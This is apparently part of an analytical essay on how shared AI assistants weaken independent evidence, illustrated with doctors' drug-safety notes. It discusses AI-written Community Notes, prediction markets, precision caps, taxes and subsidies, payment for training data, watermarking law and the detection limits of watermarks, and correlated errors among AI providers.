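Suppose ten doctors' notes say an odd blood test is unrelated to the drug. If the doctors concluded this independently, from tests that are right 70% of the time, the odds that the drug is safe are about 4,800 to 1. If they all repeated one assistant that is right 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. Three new cases of liver injury should change a reader's mind if the notes all repeat the assistant, but should hardly matter if the notes are independent. A reader who can't tell where the notes came from therefore can't tell how much weight to give the new cases.

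A useful note would therefore record separately what the doctor observed, what the assistant answered and from which sources, and what the doctor concluded. It would also show whether the doctor reached that conclusion before or after asking the assistant. Readers could then discount repetition, and so could a model trained to recognise copies, like those Huang and colleagues tested. Listing the sources would also show when two assistants had relied on the same trial.

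A label with only the words "written with AI" would help much less because, like an AI detector, it doesn't show whether a note contains new evidence. Legal duties to label AI text share this limit unless they require more detail. Fuller notes take longer to write and depend on the writer's honesty. A doctor who fears blame for relying on an assistant has a reason not to mention it.

### What AI writers have done to Community Notes

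In Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that a note appears only if enough raters with diverse perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rated them. X then opened the system to AI writers. In February 2026, X's own model, Grok, began drafting notes that contributors refine through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Eight AI bots wrote 50% of notes, according to a headline listed with Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta says X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

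AI-written notes seem reasonably good. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters judged 13.1% of an AI writer's notes helpful enough to show, compared with 18.0% of human notes. They rejected 1.1% of the AI's notes as unhelpful and 4.1% of the human ones. The AI submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalises, but it still had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which presents X's own system, reports that AI writers have added speed and increased the number of helpful notes.

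The ratings matter more for pooling than the drafts do, because an AI draft is only a proposal. A thousand raters who each check it against what they know still contribute separate judgements, but they contribute almost none if they ask Grok whether its own note is correct. The rule about diverse perspectives wouldn't catch this, because raters who disagree about politics can still get the same wrong answer from the same assistant. X could reduce the risk by asking some raters to judge a claim before showing them the note.

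Raters also can't approve evidence that no one has submitted. An eyewitness can write a note about something that appears nowhere online, but an AI writer depends on what it can find. DiResta points out that many websites try to keep bots out. So as AI takes over the writing, it matters whether people with first-hand knowledge still write notes.

Crowdsourced fact-checking covers fewer false posts when it has to wait for people to agree. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that crowdsourced fact-checks on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. AI writers can help, since a system that needs people to write every note will miss many false posts.

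### Paying people for what the price leaves out

Prediction markets reward people for evidence that others lack. Suppose a market pays 1 if a later study finds the drug safe, and the assistant's answer has moved the price to 0.90. A doctor who trades on the assistant's answer alone earns nothing on average. A doctor with a contrary blood test puts the chance of safety at 79% and expects to profit by selling. If the price fully reflects each trade, it falls to 0.79, and two more doctors with contrary tests bring it to 0.62 and then 0.41. The price now implies that the drug is probably unsafe, which none of the three doctors would have concluded from the assistant's answer and their own test alone.

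AI traders could make a market work better or worse. They can spot a wrong price quickly, but if many people use the same model, their trades push the price towards the model's mistakes. Galanis studied only agents trading with each other, and Spiro's data on Metaculus forecasters cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release. Neither study shows whether people with first-hand evidence still trade once AI agents dominate a market.

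A market also needs a question that someone will eventually settle. Settling a question about a rare side effect may take years, and few doctors would tie up money for that long. Trading on patients' test results would also raise ethical problems.

### Evidence that people tell only to an assistant

Filing a safety report takes extra time and doesn't help the patient. Doctors who never file one may still describe the case to an assistant, because the answer might help. A median of 94% of adverse reactions go unreported, so these questions could contain far more first-hand evidence than the official registers. Doctors also write their first message before seeing the assistant's answer, which gives it an advantage over a finished note.

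To use this evidence, the company that runs the assistant would have to extract the drug, dose, dates and test result, and keep them separate from anything the assistant wrote. It would also have to recognise repeated questions about the same patient, whether they come from one doctor or several. Researchers have already studied how 950,000 clinicians used OpenEvidence, so analysing questions in bulk is feasible.

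Counts of questions would still need careful interpretation. Doctors ask when something looks odd, so 300 questions about liver injuries don't show how common the injuries are unless someone knows how many patients take the drug. A news story could also prompt many questions without any new cases.

Privacy limits what the company can share. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare reaction in a small town can identify the patient. One statistical method adds deliberate errors to the reports. Each doctor's software reports truthfully three times in four whether the doctor has seen an injury, and otherwise reports the opposite, so no single report reliably shows what the doctor has seen. If 2% of doctors had seen an injury, about 26% of reports would say so, and an analyst could work back to the 2%. But the analyst would need about 39 times as many reports to get an estimate as precise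 as one from truthful reports. The method works much better for common events, but the events that the registers miss are rare.

Manipulation also limits this method. Once a manufacturer knows questions can trigger a warning, it has a reason to flood the assistant with reassuring cases, and a competitor has a reason to invent injuries. The assistant's company could accept only reports from licensed doctors or ask for a matching patient record, but each check requires it to know more about the people involved. Doctors who know their questions will be passed on may also leave out the details that make those questions useful.

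These problems matter less if the questions only trigger further investigation. When several doctors ask similar questions, the assistant could ask them whether they want to file a report, with the details already filled in for them to check. A drug-safety agency could then order blood tests for a random sample of patients who take the drug, including those whose doctors suspected nothing.

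## Rules on training data, accuracy and payment

When a hospital records doctors' first judgements or pays for extra tests, it bears the cost, but much of the benefit goes to others. Governments could change these incentives with limits, taxes, payments or labels, but most proposals for such measures were designed for other problems and address only part of this one.

### Making advice less accurate on purpose

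In the model of costly learning by Acemoglu and colleagues, good advice about a patient discourages the close examination that adds to general knowledge. Their remedy is for a regulator to add random error to the advice. If the advice has precision τ and the added error has precision κ, the doctor receives advice of precision

1 / (1/τ + 1/κ)

In the first example discussed for that model, with an elasticity of effort of 1, welfare was highest at a precision of about 3. Advice of precision 10 has an error variance of 0.1, so the regulator would have to add an error with a variance of 0.23 to bring it down to that level.

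The full policy has two phases. The regulator first suspends all AI advice, then allows it back with a permanent cap on its precision. The proof applies to communities with an elasticity above 4, where general knowledge has a tipping point. The suspension makes people gather more evidence, which lifts general knowledge above the tipping point, and the cap keeps it there. In a July 2026 summary, the MIT Stone Center calls both phases necessary in general, but according to the paper, a community with enough general knowledge can skip the suspension.

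Suspending advice before capping its precision can speed the recovery of general knowledge. Take the earlier community with an elasticity of 5, where the best precision was 0.4, and suppose its general knowledge has declined until it is good enough only 25% of the time. The model's equations imply that general knowledge takes about 40 periods to recover to 90% if the regulator caps precision at 0.4 immediately, but seven if the regulator suspends advice first. The suspension also withholds correct advice from patients who need it now. If the available advice had a precision of 10, the chance of successful treatment would fall from 25% to 17% in the first period.

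The policy is still optimal in the model because Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during any finite transition don't affect the result. A regulator who cared about today's patients might choose a shorter suspension or none. The proof also compares the policy only with other ways of adding error to advice. In the same model, sharing findings more widely raises welfare without withholding advice from anyone.

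Nobody knows where to set the cap, because nobody has measured the elasticity. A cap of 3 would cause general knowledge to collapse in the community with an elasticity of 5, while a cap of 0.4 would leave welfare at about 0.77 instead of 0.91 in the community with an elasticity of 1.

Users could also get around the cap by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. Because the added errors are independent, a doctor who asked four times would get advice with a precision of about 6.3 instead of 3. To prevent this, the assistant would have to add the same error each time the same doctor asked.

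Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a company that did so alone would lose customers to rivals. An international cap would be hard to define, because accuracy has many dimensions, and hard to check across borders. They think rules for particular professions and usage warnings like those on medicines are more realistic.

### When a worse adviser leads to better decisions

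A less accurate adviser can also improve decisions straight away if people fear being wrong alone. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a person who sees an AI's answer and a private signal, and who would rather share a mistake with the AI than make it alone.

Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of being safe, and a doctor's blood test is right 70% of the time. The doctor's payoff is 1 for a correct decision, -1 for a mistake shared with the AI, and -3 for a mistake made against its advice. If the AI is right less than 63.6% of the time, the doctor uses both the test and the AI, and decides correctly about 71% of the time. Just above that accuracy, the doctor always follows the AI, and the chance of a correct decision drops to about 64%. The AI's accuracy has to rise by almost eight percentage points to bring that chance back to its earlier level.

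The drop occurs when the AI warns of harm but the blood test is reassuring. Even when the warning has only a one-in-three chance of being right, the doctor follows it to avoid the larger penalty. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the drop disappears. A hospital could therefore prevent the drop without changing the AI's accuracy if it stopped punishing doctors more harshly for reasonable decisions that go against the AI. Lagziel and Tsodikovich likewise point out that an outsider can change how people use the AI by adjusting the payoffs those people face. The model covers a single decision, so it doesn't show whether other doctors would learn more.

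### Taxing or subsidising AI use

*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) treats damage to future training data as a kind of pollution. Firms in its model choose between people and an AI that has seen the whole record of past decisions. The AI often performs better because of this record, but its decisions mostly repeat what the record contains. People see less of the record and rely more on their private information, so their decisions add more new information. Each firm ignores its small effect on the data that everyone's AI will later learn from.

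Whether the government should tax AI or subsidise it depends on who sets the price. Suppose an answer costs 10 to supply and does damage worth 3 to future data, so the efficient price is 13. Competing suppliers charge 10, so people use too much AI, and a tax of 3 corrects this. A monopolist might charge 16, partly to increase its profit and partly to protect the data that its own future sales depend on. People then use too little AI, and the government should subsidise it.

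In the paper's simulation, the best subsidy under monopoly starts at about 11% of the price and falls to about 3%. The government has to allow for the monopolist raising its price in response. But a subsidy is better than a tax only if the monopolist plans ahead. With three competing firms that consider only current profits, the best policy in the simulation is still a tax. Today's market has several large providers, and the paper doesn't model a small group of rivals that plan ahead, so it gives no clear case for a subsidy now.

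The size of the tax is also uncertain. The paper estimates that AI output adds only 8% as much new information as human work, based on experiments in which image models learned only from the output of earlier models. Developers who keep old human data avoid much of the damage this causes. The paper also says that reasoning models may be adding more new information, and that a tax would be wrong where AI improves the data.

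A tax on AI use is also an imprecise way to keep people contributing evidence, because a doctor who examines a patient, asks the assistant and reports the case pays the same as one who only copies the answer. A discount for users who report what they observed would target the missing evidence more directly.

### Paying for training data

Payment could give people a reason to keep contributing, but it is unsettled whether US developers owe anything for training data. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes two court decisions from 2025. One held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that its use of pirated copies was not. The other held that Meta's use of pirated books was fair use, but warned that the authors who sued might have won with better evidence. Copyright also protects wording but not facts, so even if a publisher got paid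 for a case report, a developer could still use the blood test result in it for free.

Paying creators for training data can even lose them customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside output from an AI trained on it. If creators aren't paid for their data, one who sells nothing leaves and takes her data with her, so the platform keeps the price of creators' work low enough for both to make sales. If the platform has to share its AI revenue with them, the weaker creator stays even if she sells nothing, so the platform can raise the price of creators' work and steer customers to the AI.

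Suppose the creators' work has qualities of 0.5 and 0.8, they receive half the relevant revenue, and each loses 5% of their quality by taking part. By the paper's equations, the creators together serve about 58% of customers without payment for data and 7.5% with it. The weaker creator's share falls from 14% to zero. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases. Both creators earn more with payment, but customers are worse off.

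The pool of knowledge might not suffer if a displaced creator kept supplying new observations. But Luo and colleagues assume that the quality of her work never changes, so we can't tell from their model whether she would. Payment for past work gives her no extra reason to make new observations, just as a doctor paid for old case reports has no extra reason to order a blood test today.

In Dai and colleagues' model, creators choose how much effort to make. Strong individual property rights still lead to too little effort, because an AI company with few rivals can pay low prices. The company also prefers representative data, so it underpays the most original creators the most, which the paper calls an "originality penalty". This would be a serious problem for drug safety, because the first report of a rare side effect looks unlike the rest of the data.

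The paper also describes a "curse of precision". People rely more on a good model, so their work becomes more alike and the next model gets worse, even if the company keeps buying new human work. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to what their work adds to social welfare. They assume that the intermediary knows everything it needs to calculate this, so they present the idea as a benchmark, not a finished policy.

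Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that paying by volume can encourage people to submit large amounts of AI output. In the model, a platform can get more valuable human work without detecting AI by paying some creators extra according to what they contribute. But value in the model means what the audience likes, which is a poor measure of evidence about a rare disease.

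*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies creators whose work improves their rivals' work through a shared AI. Contests that award a prize for the best work, or divide a fund by relative quality, may never lead to a stable outcome. Paying each creator a fixed share of the value of their own work leads to one, as long as the platform can measure quality. For doctors, this suggests a fixed fee for each complete, checked observation instead of a prize for the best case report. The fee should be the same whether or not the observation agrees with the assistant. The main cost would be checking for duplicates and invented patients.

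### Marking text that an AI wrote

The European Union now requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duty covers text, images, audio and video. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, and older systems had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that this grace period has ended and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

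The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains a separate EU duty, which requires publishers to put clear, visible labels on deepfakes and on AI text about matters of public interest. The AI Act exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A reviewer who defers to the AI could therefore remove the need for a label without adding any evidence.

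China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on some AI content, including text, and hidden labels in file data. California's AI Transparency Act, which a 2025 amendment scheduled to start on 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text, so it wouldn't help anyone filter doctors' notes.

The EU's voluntary code recommends combining methods of marking AI-generated content. The law firm PLMJ lists digitally signed data attached to a file and a hidden watermark in the content itself. Keeping a log of what the AI wrote can help but isn't enough alone. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text.

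These marks can't reliably separate human text from AI text because editing can remove them. Chaimanowong cites research showing that people can remove some of them by editing the content or taking a screenshot. Data attached to a file is also lost when a doctor copies the words into a patient's record.

A watermark in the choice of words lasts longer, but it can be detected only if there is enough text. Suppose it makes a model pick three quarters of its words from a secret half of the vocabulary, while people pick half of theirs from it. A 200-word answer would then contain about seven standard deviations more secret words than chance predicts. If a doctor reworded half of the answer, the excess would fall to about 3.5 standard deviations, and an unedited 40-word note would reach only about 3.2. A developer filtering billions of pages might set the detection threshold at four standard deviations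 to avoid discarding much human text, and would then usually miss both the edited answer and the short note.

Developers can therefore use marks to remove some unedited AI text from training data, but a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Readers may have difficulty checking for marks. Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people can't access the detectors. A developer who deleted all marked text would also lose AI-drafted reports of real blood tests.

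### Whether more providers would help

Competition policy could bring more AI providers into the market, but their answers might still share many errors. At the error correlation Chen found among newer models on mostly easy questions, ten models are worth only 1.9 independent models, compared with 1.6 for three. Three models with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth more than those ten. Regulators who want independent answers should therefore consider how much providers' errors overlap as well as the number of providers.

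More competition between AI providers could also reduce the supply of evidence. In *Generative AI and Data Quality*, competition lowers prices, so people use more AI and produce less new information. The paper doesn't measure whether different providers make different mistakes, so it doesn't show whether any gain from more independent answers would outweigh this loss. Hospitals could check for shared mistakes by giving several assistants the same difficult cases with confirmed diagnoses. They could then choose assistants that make different mistakes, although this might mean passing over the most accurate one.

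The next table compares the measures. No study has tested any of them against all four failures, so the ratings combine the results above with what they imply for the doctors' example.

| Measure | Ignored signals | Shared errors | Double counting | Evidence never gathered | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend AI advice, then cap its accuracy | May help | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if the cap is right | Theory, from Acemoglu and colleagues | Withholds correct advice |
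| Reduce the extra penalty for being wrong alone | Helps | May help | Little effect | Unknown | Theory, from Lagziel and Tsodikovich | Some doctors may overrule good advice |
| Tax AI use | May help | May help | May help | May help | Simulation in *Generative AI and Data Quality* | Discourages useful questions too |
| Pay for existing content | No effect | No effect | Worse if pay depends on volume | Little effect | Theory, from Luo and colleagues and Chaimanowong | Higher prices for customers |
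| Pay a fixed fee for each checked observation | Helps | May help | Helps if checks find duplicates | Helps | Indirect theory, from Ohayon and colleagues | Checking and fraud |
| Mark AI text | No effect | No effect | Helps a little | No effect | Law in force, with known ways to remove marks | Filters may discard real observations |
| Bring in more providers | Little effect | Helps only if their errors differ | Little effect | May make it worse | Measured error correlations and a simulation | Cheaper AI may replace more human work |
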